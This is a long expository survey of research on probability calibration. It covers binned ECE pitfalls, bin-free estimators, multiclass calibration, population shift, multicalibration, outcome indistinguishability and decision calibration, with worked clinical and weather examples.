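The model is calibrated because its probabilities match the illness rates in both columns, where 80 of the 200 patients on the left and 120 of the 200 on the right are ill. The doctor's judgement is informative too, since 30 percent of the patients the doctor considers unlikely to be ill are ill, compared with 70 percent of the others. But among the patients the doctor considers unlikely to be ill, those to whom the model gives a higher probability are ill less often. Perhaps the model treats old scars on an X-ray as a warning sign, and the doctor can see that they are harmless.

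If the threshold is 30 percent, the best policy is to treat everyone except the patients in the upper right-hand cell. No reasonable doctor would find this policy, because it means treating a patient when the model's predicted probability is 40 percent and not treating a similar patient when it is 60 percent. Treating both groups or neither results in a loss 100 × 0.05 = 5 higher than that of the best policy.

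Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence human-aligned if the frequency of the event never falls when the model's confidence, the human's, or both go up. If this holds, some reasonable policy is also the best one. They prove that a model can achieve alignment through multicalibration, by being calibrated separately at each level of the human's confidence. In the example, a multicalibrated model would give figures of 35, 25, 45 and 95 percent, and the doctor could apply the threshold to them directly. But the model needs the doctor's confidence as an input before it can give its figure.

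They tested these ideas on an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The participants dated paintings, detected sarcasm in online comments, recognised cities in photographs and guessed from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. They gave their confidence before and after seeing a model's confidence. The table shows the frequencies' largest violation of the alignment condition, along with the AUC of the model, of people alone and of people who had seen the model's advice.

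| Task | Worst misalignment | Model alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with advice did better than the model only on cities, the task with the best alignment, and only by 0.003. This is weak evidence for the theory. The city model also had the lowest ECE of the four, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the result with caution until someone varies the alignment of a model within a single task. Their theorem doesn't depend on the data, though, and shows that calibrating a model on its own can leave its knowledge in conflict with an expert adviser's.

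### How people respond to calibrated figures

All these results assume that people understand probabilities and compare them with a threshold. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) studies what non-experts do when they see calibrated probabilities.

Two experiments used neural networks trained to predict rain in Australia and the repayment of loans, then recalibrated with isotonic regression. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Each participant saw 20 cases. In the rain experiment, 150 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the prediction, and won or lost up to 10 cents per loan depending on the outcome. After each case, participants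 in both experiments learned the actual outcome and rated their trust in the model.

Nizri and colleagues showed different groups different versions of the predictions, including the original figures, the calibrated figures, and figures corrected using prospect theory. According to this theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the formula and setting used in the experiment, a stated 90 percent feels like about 79 percent and a stated 10 percent like about 17. The correction exaggerates the figures to compensate. If people respond to 90 percent as though it were 80, the system shows 90 when the calibrated probability is 80.

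Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings, which was slightly higher than with the original figures for rain and slightly lower for loans. The corrected calibrated figures produced the highest correlation in both experiments, and the improvement over calibration alone was statistically significant in each (p < 0.05). Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, except that people trusted a control version with random outcomes less.

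The experiment measured how closely people followed the predictions, not how well they decided. Someone who cancels a picnic at a 30 percent chance of rain and someone who cancels only at 70 percent may both be using the forecast sensibly. More extreme probabilities could also raise the correlation by producing more extreme ratings, without improving people's choices. The stakes were imaginary for rain and tiny for loans. But an earlier study by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou (2022), which Nizri and colleagues cite, did measure the accuracy of people's final answers, and found that it could improve when a model appeared more confident than it was.

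Exaggerated probabilities harm anyone who takes them literally. Suppose you act only when the probability is at least 85 percent, and the calibrated probability is 80 percent. If the system shows you 90 percent, you will act when you shouldn't, with an average loss of 0.05 each time. A forecaster cannot help both you and people who discount high probabilities by showing everyone the same number.

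## When measured calibration misleads

The guarantees for decision-makers apply to forecasts that are actually calibrated, but users usually learn only that the forecasts had a low ECE on some set of past cases. That measured ECE can be low for badly miscalibrated forecasts and high for perfectly calibrated ones. Even an accurate measurement may cover only part of what a model forecasts, or come from a population unlike the user's.

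### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of about 65 percent and another 100 a risk of about 75 percent.

| Stated risk | Patients | Fall ill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 65% | 100 | 45 | 20 points too high |
| About 75% | 100 | 95 | 20 points too low |
| Both groups in one bin | 200 | 140 | None |

An analyst who uses five equal bins puts all 200 patients in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. The average forecast there is 70 percent and 70 percent of the patients fall ill, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins the groups separate, and the ECE is 0.20 because the model is overconfident about one group and underconfident about the other.

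Narrower bins cause a different problem because they hold fewer cases, so chance alone can produce gaps between the average forecast and the observed frequency. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared gap in a bin with n_b cases and forecasts near p has an expected value of about p(1 − p)/n_b. The bin's weight is n_b/n, where n is the total number of cases, so it adds about p(1 − p)/n to the squared version of ECE, however many cases it holds. Since p(1 − p) averages 1/6 across the forecasts, K bins add about K/(6n) in total. Chatterjee and Barber derive this figure, with a correction for empty bins.

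| Bins | Forecasts | Expected squared ECE | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 10 | 100 | 0.017 | 13 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.106 | 33 points |

All of this apparent miscalibration is noise. Too few bins therefore hide real errors, and too many create false ones. The right number depends on how quickly the errors change as the forecast probability changes, which nobody knows in advance. Chatterjee and Barber describe forecasts whose errors swing between 20 points too low and 20 points too high 25 times over the range. The true squared error is 0.04, but ten bins would show at most 0.016, even with unlimited data. In practice, changing the number of bins can also change which of two models looks better calibrated, as in two earlier studies cited by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*.

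### Why the exact error is out of reach

A weather service that only forecasts eleven round probabilities can measure calibration without bins. This fails when a model produces a different probability for nearly every case, because each probability then has only one outcome to compare it with. Computing Murphy's terms without bins fails for the same reason.

Suppose the forecasts in two populations take many different values, all very close to 50 percent. In the first population, each event is an independent coin toss, so the forecasts are calibrated. In the second, each value always goes with the same outcome, but the outcomes follow no pattern from one value to the next. Everyone given 0.50132 falls ill, for example, and everyone given 0.50133 stays well. The frequency at each value is therefore 0 or 1, and the squared calibration error is about 0.25. As long as no value appears twice in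 the records, the two populations look alike, so any estimate of the calibration error must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state the general result that if a model can give every value in some interval around c, no estimator can guarantee an average error below c(1 − c)/2, whatever the sample size.

The irregular population is absurd, and anyone willing to assume that frequencies change smoothly can rule it out, but the data cannot confirm that assumption. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a method that guarantees a low ECE for every population must usually restrict its forecasts to a limited set of values. This excludes ordinary logistic regression, whose forecasts vary continuously.

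Exact calibration error can also jump when forecasts barely change. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, the event never happens in half of all cases (type A) and always happens in the other half (type B). A forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated. One who says 49 percent for A and 51 percent for B has a calibration error of 0.49, even though each forecast has moved only one percentage point and the Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.24. Binned ECE is also unstable, because it depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of bins (and not too many), the 49 and 51 percent forecasts share the middle bin and the ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 50 percent separates them and the ECE is 0.49.

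There is some reason for the jump. Like Foster and Hart's forecaster who said 75 and 25 percent, the one who says 49 and 51 sorts the cases perfectly and only gives them the wrong probabilities. But 0.49 is a strange measure of how far the stated figures are from calibration, because changing them by one point would remove the whole error.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring that change directly. The distance from calibration is the smallest average adjustment that would turn the forecasts x into perfectly calibrated forecasts z:

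$$\text{distance}=\min_{z\ \text{calibrated}}E\,|x-z|$$

For the forecaster who says 49 and 51 it is 0.01. Computing it in general requires knowing the cases themselves, since the adjusted forecasts may treat two cases differently even if both had the same figure. An older measure, smooth calibration error, needs only forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{smooth error}=\max_w\,E\big[w(x)\,(y-x)\big]$$

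Here w gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. Positive weights increase the result where the forecasts are too low, and negative weights increase it where they are too high. Without the limit on differences, the maximum would be the exact calibration error. The limit lets the weights for 49 and 51 percent differ by only 0.02, so the maximum is 0.245 × 0.02, or about 0.005.

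Smooth calibration error changes little when the forecasts change little, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate it, but it determines the distance to calibration only loosely. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can leave the true distance uncertain by as much as a square root. Under the bound in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026), if the smallest distance compatible with the data is 0.01, the largest could be as much as 0.4. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that largest distance is the adjustment needed when all cases with the same forecast must be changed together, as they are in recalibration.

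Błasiok and colleagues recommend that analysts who want to keep their bins shift all the boundaries by one random amount and add the average bin width to the result. This gives an upper bound on the distance, but with ten bins it adds 0.1 to every score.

### Testing calibration and protecting decisions

A small distance from calibration does not protect someone who acts on the forecasts. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which the event happens in 75 percent of cases. The model says 74.9 percent whenever it is going to happen and 75.1 percent whenever it isn't. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But a user with a decision threshold of 75 percent acts in exactly the wrong cases. With losses of 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a miss, the average loss is

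$$0.25\times0.75+0.75\times0.25=0.375$$

A constant forecast of 75 percent would have halved the loss, and doing the opposite of the model's recommendations would have eliminated it.

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if a finite sample is enough to estimate it, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. Exact calibration error is actionable, because a user choosing between two actions never has more regret than its value, but it isn't testable. Distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. Their compromise, cutoff calibration error, takes the largest total error over any interval of forecasts:

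$$\text{cutoff error}=\max_{\text{intervals }I}\Big|E\big[(y-x)\,\mathbf 1(x\in I)\big]\Big|$$

In the example, the cutoff error is about 0.19, which signals a problem. A user who takes the forecasts literally has a regret of at most twice the cutoff error, compared with any rule under which a higher forecast never turns action into inaction. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that nobody carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. However, the sampling guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 cases, their formula guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.22 of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, though typical errors may be much smaller.

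Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no calibration measure can protect users against every alternative rule if they take each forecast exactly as stated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a different figure between one third and two thirds every day. A rule written in hindsight can always match each figure to that day's outcome and never err, while the forecaster's Brier score is at least 1/9. The forecaster therefore appears to have caused substantial regret, however long the record.

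They propose changing how people use the forecasts. If users round each figure to a coarse grid before acting, figures repeat and hindsight rules lose their advantage. The rounding is random, so 0.76 becomes 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 otherwise, which preserves the average. With the model that outputs 74.9% and 75.1%, rounding to tenths makes the user act about half the time in both kinds of case. The resulting loss is about 0.19, the same as with the constant forecast. Rounding stops the last digit from misleading users, but it also removes the information that digit contained.

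Bairaktari and colleagues use this idea to build a measure that bounds the regret of users who round. Halving its estimation error takes roughly four times as many cases, compared with eight times for a binned ECE with a similar guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues obtain a related guarantee for smooth calibration error by having users add a little random noise to each forecast. Both guarantees depend on users following the procedure, which few people who read a probability off a screen will do.

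### Estimating the error without bins

Two estimators from 2026 keep the familiar calibration errors as their target and look for better ways to estimate them. Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE starts by sorting the cases by forecast. It then multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's and averages the products:

$$\text{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-x_i)(y_{i+1}-x_{i+1})$$

If two cases have nearly the same forecast and their outcomes are independent, the product of their errors equals the squared calibration gap on average. For calibrated forecasts, these products average zero, so noise doesn't accumulate as it does in small bins. In the example of the 200 patients, errors average −0.2 in one group and +0.2 in the other. The products of neighbours' errors average 0.04 in both groups, so the groups' opposite errors don't cancel.

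On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls well short only if the errors change direction very often relative to the number of cases. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. The true value was unknown, so they used a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. RankECE came closer to that reference than binned estimates did.

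*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates miscalibration by recalibrating the forecasts. The miscalibration term equals the gain from the best recalibration, so the method fits a recalibration curve to part of the data and measures how much it improves a proper score on the rest. No fitted curve can do better than the best one, so on average the estimate can be too low but not too high. Ordinary ECE can't be expressed with the usual kind of proper score, but the paper gives a simpler method for it. The curve only has to predict whether each forecast is too high or too low, and the estimate is the average of y − x (outcome minus forecast), with the sign reversed wherever the curve predicts "too high".

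Berta and colleagues took the forecasts of 176 real two-class models and generated new outcomes from calibration curves learned on real data, so that they could check the estimates against a known truth. Most estimators fitted to the same data they were judging overestimated ECE in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the versions of V-ECE. The default version of V-ECE typically recovered 84 percent of the true ECE but only 37 percent of the squared error. A high V-ECE is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one is weaker evidence of calibration. Berta and colleagues also note that the outcomes were generated by another model, so the errors may be rougher, and harder to recover, than real ones.

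### Calibration with several classes

A model that chooses among several classes, such as three possible diagnoses, issues a whole distribution, and a test may examine only part of it. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) separates three properties:

- Confidence calibration, the property behind Guo and colleagues' version of ECE, concerns only whether the class with the highest probability is correct as often as stated.
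- Classwise calibration applies the ordinary definition to each class separately.
- Multiclass calibration requires that, among cases with the same full distribution, all the classes occur in the stated proportions.

With two classes the properties coincide. With three, a model can have the weakest and badly lack the strongest. Suppose it gives the same distribution to 100 patients:

| | Harmless | Mild infection | Dangerous infection |
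|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Patients | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The top diagnosis is right for 60 patients, so the model has perfect confidence calibration and the usual ECE for classifiers is 0. But 30 patients have the dangerous infection, three times as many as forecast. A doctor who treats for the infection only when its forecast risk is at least 20 percent would treat nobody and miss all 30. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls this top-class version the most common form of calibration, and warns about applications where a less likely outcome has severe consequences.

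Confidence calibration also pools predictions of different labels. Suppose a model labels 50 photographs "cat" and 50 "dog", each with 60 percent confidence, and 45 of the "cat" labels and 15 of the "dog" labels are correct. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy of 60 percent but is 30 points off for each label. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) therefore proposes testing each predicted label separately.

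Checking every class would expose the dangerous infection, but it can miss errors in how the probabilities combine. An example in *Classifier Calibration* has four groups of ten cases:

| Forecast for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Cases in classes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 4, 2, 4 |
| 40%, 60%, 0% | 5, 5, 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 3, 4, 3 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 2, 7, 1 |

The model gives class 1 a probability of 40 percent in 20 cases, and class 1 occurs in 8 of them. Every other probability it gives for any class also matches how often that class occurs. Yet the classes do not occur in the stated proportions in any row.

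Testing the whole distribution requires far more data. If a model rounds its probabilities to tenths, it has 11 possible forecasts for two classes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* reports that checking calibration across the whole distribution becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes. V-ECE makes this easier by fitting a recalibration model instead of sorting forecasts into bins. In tests with 3 to 26 classes, it typically recovered 72 percent of the total error across classes, so it can help detect miscalibration but can't certify that there is none.

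### Other populations and later periods

Even a perfect estimate of calibration would describe only the population and period that supplied the data. Suppose a forecast of 70 percent is calibrated where half of all patients have an illness. In a town where only 20 percent have it, but sick and healthy patients each have the same mix of features as before, the odds of illness at that forecast fall from 7:3 to 7:12. About 37 percent of the patients with that forecast are now ill. The model's AUC doesn't change, because it measures only how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

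Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested how a change of patients affects models that predict chronic kidney disease (CKD). The first data set covered 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5 percent of whom had CKD. Eniolade used 279 of them to train five models, 60 to recalibrate the models and 61 to test them. Isotonic regression gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the models, while naive Bayes had its lowest ECE without recalibration. Eniolade then applied the lowest-ECE version of each model to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7 percent of whom had CKD.

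| | Vellore, 61 patients | Boston, 97 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.00 for all five | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

The Boston figures are about as bad as they can be. The calibration curves all lay below the diagonal, so each model's average forecast equals the disease rate plus its ECE. These averages were between 92 and 100 percent, which means the models gave nearly every patient a very high probability of being ill.

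Eniolade names the lower disease rate as the most direct cause, but it can't explain much of the poor performance in Boston. In Vellore the models separated sick and healthy patients perfectly, with forecasts close to 0 and 1. If those forecasts had stayed right for both groups, a smaller share of sick patients would have left the AUC at 1.00 and the ECE near zero. A more likely cause is a mismatch between the two sets of records. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. The near-random ranking suggests that the records also differed in other ways, because serum creatinine was among the inputs and the Boston diagnoses came from a formula based on it.

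Eniolade calls the Boston test a stress test, not an external validation, because the 97 patients come from a demonstration dataset meant for workshops. The test therefore doesn't estimate how much calibration would worsen at a typical new hospital, but it does show that a model can have an excellent ECE, even after recalibration, and still fail completely elsewhere. The Vellore result was also less certain than it looked, since a model that is wrong about one patient in 20 would still get 61 in a row right about 4 percent of the time.

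Models' predictions can also diverge while each model continues to pass its tests. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two linear models to infer temperature from an air-quality station's other readings. Both used absolute and relative humidity, and each also used two chemical sensors that the other did not. The models learned from the first 60 percent of the record and were then applied to the last 20 percent, after a gap during which the sensors' behaviour had changed.

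Žliobaitė found that the models performed similarly on three standard checks: mean squared error, calibration, and how quickly they lost accuracy as random noise was added to the inputs. For a quantity like temperature, calibration means that intervals meant to contain the true value, say, 80 percent of the time do so about that often. But the difference between the models' readings changed systematically with the true temperature. Suppose one thermometer reads two degrees high on hot days and two degrees low on cold ones, and another does the reverse. Their squared errors are identical, and intervals of the same width contain the true temperature equally often. But their estimates of how much hotter summers are than winters would differ by eight degrees.

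Žliobaitė concludes that neither model's output should be called a measurement of temperature, because the value depends on which acceptable model one happened to train. The evidence is a single demonstration with sensors chosen for the purpose, and the paper plots the disagreement without giving its size in numbers. The demonstration also concerns intervals around a quantity, not probabilities of yes-or-no events. Žliobaitė does not object to using such models for prediction. The practical advice is to train several acceptable models and compare their outputs case by case, which no test of a single model can replace.

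## Stronger forms of calibration

A model can be calibrated and still give the wrong probabilities for everyone with a particular genetic marker, or lead users to expect much smaller losses than they suffer. Since 2017, computer scientists have proposed stronger conditions. These still require stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, but they apply that requirement to many groups of cases or to the decisions people base on the forecasts.

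### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) is about unfair predictions, such as those a bank might use in lending. If the members of a community are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage, a bank's model could give every member the community's average probability of repaying. The model would be calibrated within the community, but the bank would turn away members whose own records show they could repay.

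Their remedy starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group S on the list:

$$P(Y=1\mid X=v,\ \text{case in }S)=v$$

for every probability v that the model uses. In practice they allow an error of up to α and ignore a small fraction of each group. The list can be very long. It might contain every group that one can define by combining four recorded attributes, such as women over 60 who smoke and live in a city.

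The procedure for reaching multicalibration is simple:

1. Start with any forecasts, such as 50 percent for everyone or the output of an existing model.
2. Search for a group and a forecast level at which the average forecast differs from the event frequency by more than α, skipping combinations with too few cases.
3. Add the difference to all the forecasts in that combination, keeping them between 0 and 1.
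4. Repeat the search until it finds no such gap.

Suppose the clinic whose model ignores a genetic marker applies this procedure to its 2,000 patients. The search finds the 100 patients who have the marker and a stated risk of 10 percent. Since 55 of them fell ill, the procedure raises their stated risk to 55 percent. The 10 percent level had been calibrated as a whole, but only 45 of the 900 patients left at that level fell ill. The next search finds this gap, and the procedure lowers their stated risk to 5 percent. It has to keep searching because correcting one combination can create a gap in another.

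It stops because every correction improves the Brier score. Suppose a combination contains n_S of the n cases, and its average error, outcome minus forecast, is g. Adding g to those forecasts lowers the Brier score by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\left[(y_i-x_i)^2-(y_i-x_i-g)^2\right]=\frac{n_S}{n}\,g^2$$

The clinic's corrections lower the score by 0.05 × 0.45² and 0.45 × 0.05², which add up to the model's entire grouping loss. If the clinic corrected only gaps of at least 10 points in combinations with at least 5 percent of the patients, each correction would lower the score by at least 0.0005. The score starts at 0.09 and cannot fall below zero, so the clinic could make at most 180 corrections. But it would stop after one correction and leave the 900 patients without the marker at 10 percent, although the correct figure is 5 percent.

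Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of models, some multicalibrated model has an expected Brier score within 6α of that of the best model in the set. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that achieving this requires a more complex model. In practice, according to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the developer stores the list of corrections and applies them one at a time to the forecast for each new case.

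### The cost of more groups

The protection that multicalibration gives depends on the choice of groups. Suppose nobody in the clinic's high-risk half has the marker, and the only groups listed are patients with the marker and patients without it. Of the 1,900 patients without it, 945 fell ill. A forecaster who says 55 percent for everyone with the marker and 49.7 percent for everyone else is perfectly multicalibrated but has a Brier score of almost 0.25. The clinic's original model fails the condition but has a better score, 0.09. A short list can therefore favour a forecaster who knows very little, because forecasting each group's base rate always meets the condition when the groups don't overlap.

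A longer list requires more data and much more computing. The procedure also decides what to correct next by looking at data it has already used, so it may end up correcting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the comparisons, a technique from differential privacy, which was developed to protect individual records. The number of cases their method needs is then roughly proportional to

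$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number, but halving α multiplies it by about 45. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. They also show that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no method can avoid a running time that grows as some power of that number in the worst case.

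Two papers from 2026 show that part of the data requirement is unavoidable. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves a lower bound on the number of cases needed, even for a short list of groups. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, the number needed grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. Jessica Hullman had raised this worry in another blog post, after hearing several theorists propose multicalibrated models as an easy way to communicate uncertainty. She cites medical researchers who consider it unrealistic to expect calibration for every combination of patient characteristics.

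*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest practical use of multicalibration so far, at the technology company Meta. According to the paper, companies had rarely used multicalibration because earlier methods needed an explicit list of groups, were too slow, and could make forecasts worse. With MCGrad, developers name only the features that matter, such as age and country. The method then trains a series of small decision trees to correct the model's errors. The trees take the model's own forecast as an extra input, so they can find combinations of features and forecast levels where the model is wrong. Training continues in rounds as long as the logarithmic score improves on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, the original model stays unchanged.

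In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it improved the logarithmic score for 88.7 percent, ECE for 86.0 percent and a measure of ranking ability for 76.7 percent. This is good evidence that the method works at scale. But Platt scaling uses only the forecast and cannot reduce grouping loss, so the live tests don't show whether retraining the original models would have helped as much.

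Some models need little correction. In the experiments of *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), one model's multicalibration error was already so low before correction that there was little left to improve, although correction generally reduced it further.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Another way to judge forecasts is to use them to simulate outcomes and see whether anyone can tell the simulation from reality. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine an auditor who receives a patient's record together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a random draw that makes the patient ill with the probability the model stated. A test A is any rule that answers yes or no on this material. The model passes if, for every test in a chosen class,

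$$\big|P(A=\text{yes}\mid\text{real outcome})-P(A=\text{yes}\mid\text{simulated outcome})\big|\le\varepsilon$$

One test checks whether a patient has the marker, a stated risk of 10 percent and the illness. For the clinic's original model, 55 of the 2,000 real outcomes meet all three conditions, compared with about 10 of the simulated ones. The difference is 2.25 percentage points, the group's share of the patients (5 percent) multiplied by its gap (45 points). Every group and forecast level has a test like this, and Dwork and colleagues prove that passing such tests is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. An auditor who tolerated a difference of 3 points would pass the clinic's model despite the 45-point gap, because the difference shrinks with the group's size.

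How much the model must get right depends on what the auditor can see. If the auditor doesn't see the forecasts, the model only needs the right average forecast within each group. If the auditor sees the forecast for each patient in the sample, the model has to be multicalibrated. Dwork and colleagues also consider auditors who can query the model about any patient or read its code. Such an auditor can use the model's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones, without solving the harder ones. For some problems, under plausible assumptions about how hard certain calculations are, no efficient model can pass, even though every test is quick to run. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the model, since past predictions alone allow only weaker tests.

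A model can pass every available test without giving the correct probability for each case. If no available test can separate patients who are bound to fall ill from those who are bound to stay well, a model that gives them all the average risk passes, and so does one that gives each patient the correct 0 or 100 percent. Roth and colleagues point out that two models can be multicalibrated on the same large collection of groups and still disagree about many individuals, because multicalibration constrains only averages within groups.

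### Decision calibration

Users mostly care about errors that affect what they do or what it costs them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore require forecasts to be right about the losses of a chosen set of users. If δ(X) is the action a user takes on hearing forecast X, and ℓ is the loss that follows, the condition is

$$E\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(X))\big]=E\big[\ell(Y,\delta(X))\big]$$

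Here Ŷ is an outcome simulated from the forecast and Y is the real one. The left-hand side is the loss users would expect if they believed the forecasts, and the right-hand side is the loss they incur. The equation must hold for every loss function in the set, paired with every decision rule that a user with a loss function in the set would follow. It holds if, for each rule and each action, the average forecast equals the frequency of the event among the cases where the rule gives that action.

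Suppose you take precautions when the chance of rain is at least 30 percent, and your losses are 0.3 for a false alarm and 0.7 for a miss.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days expected | Actual wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 100 |

You act on all 200 days, expecting 80 false alarms and a loss of 24, and you get both. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for you, although both forecast probabilities are off by 20 percentage points. They are not decision-calibrated for someone with a threshold of 50 percent, who acts only on the 80 percent days and expects 20 false alarms but gets none.

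To satisfy users with every possible threshold, a rain forecaster has to be right on average above and below each threshold, which is possible only if each forecast probability matches how often it rains. For yes-or-no events, decision calibration for all users is therefore the same as ordinary calibration. Decision calibration is more useful when there are many classes, such as possible skin diseases. The data needed to calibrate the whole distribution can grow exponentially with the number of classes, but if users choose among a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs an amount that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes.

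Zhao and colleagues also show which users the weaker conditions protect. Confidence calibration, which checks only the most likely class, is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a class or say "I don't know". It doesn't cover a doctor who has to consider an unlikely but dangerous infection.

Decision calibration guarantees that you can predict your loss, and that you would not do better by using another user's rule from the set. It doesn't guarantee that your rule is the best available. In the rain example, doing nothing on the 40 percent days would have reduced your loss from 24 to 14. A constant forecast of the base rate also satisfies decision calibration, so Zhao and colleagues require their correction procedure not to increase the squared error.

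### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

If you know only that the forecasts are decision-calibrated for you, you can't tell that the 40 percent days are drier than forecast. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* gives a rule for such situations, which is to choose the policy with the best average result in the worst case. For each policy, the worst case is the set of true frequencies, among those compatible with what you know about the forecasts' calibration, that gives the lowest average result.

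With decision calibration, the worst-case rule is to trust the forecasts. In the rain example, trusting them costs 24 whatever the true frequencies of rain on the 40 and 80 percent days, as long as the average is right. If both forecasts are exactly right, no policy does better than trusting them. Doing nothing on the 40 percent days, for example, would cost 34 in total. Because that case is possible, every other policy has a worst-case cost of at least 24.

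Users should be more cautious when the guarantee is weaker. If forecasts are right only on average within each bin, a user should act on the bin's average. For example, if forecasts of 65 and 75 percent share a bin with an average of 70 percent, a user who acts only on probabilities of at least 72 percent should not act on either forecast. If only the overall average is right, the user should ignore the individual forecasts and act on the base rate.

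The paper tests the worst-case rule on two neural networks, one that predicts daily bicycle hire and one that predicts Californian house prices. Their training guarantees, at least approximately, that the product of forecast and error averages zero, which is the only property of the forecasts that the rule relies on. The table gives the average utility of each policy, first on ordinary test data and then on outcomes chosen to be as bad as possible for someone who trusts the forecasts.

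| | Trusting the forecasts | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, worst outcomes | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Houses, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Houses, worst outcomes | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution loses 2 to 4 percent in normal conditions and gains 5 to 7 percent in the worst ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely those worst conditions are. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers constructed the bad outcomes themselves.

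### Threshold calibration

Forecasts of quantities need a separate condition, because the usual check tests only whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) call a forecaster that passes this check average-calibrated. They show that such a forecaster can still mislead a hospital that uses predicted lengths of stay to decide when to book new patients.

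Suppose a forecaster predicts that each of 100 type A patients will stay between 0 and 4 days, with all lengths equally likely, but they actually stay between 2 and 4 days. For 100 type B patients, the forecaster predicts 4 to 8 days, also equally likely, but they actually stay between 4 and 6. Type A's stays fall evenly across the upper half of the forecast percentiles and type B's across the lower half, so the forecasts as a whole pass the check perfectly.

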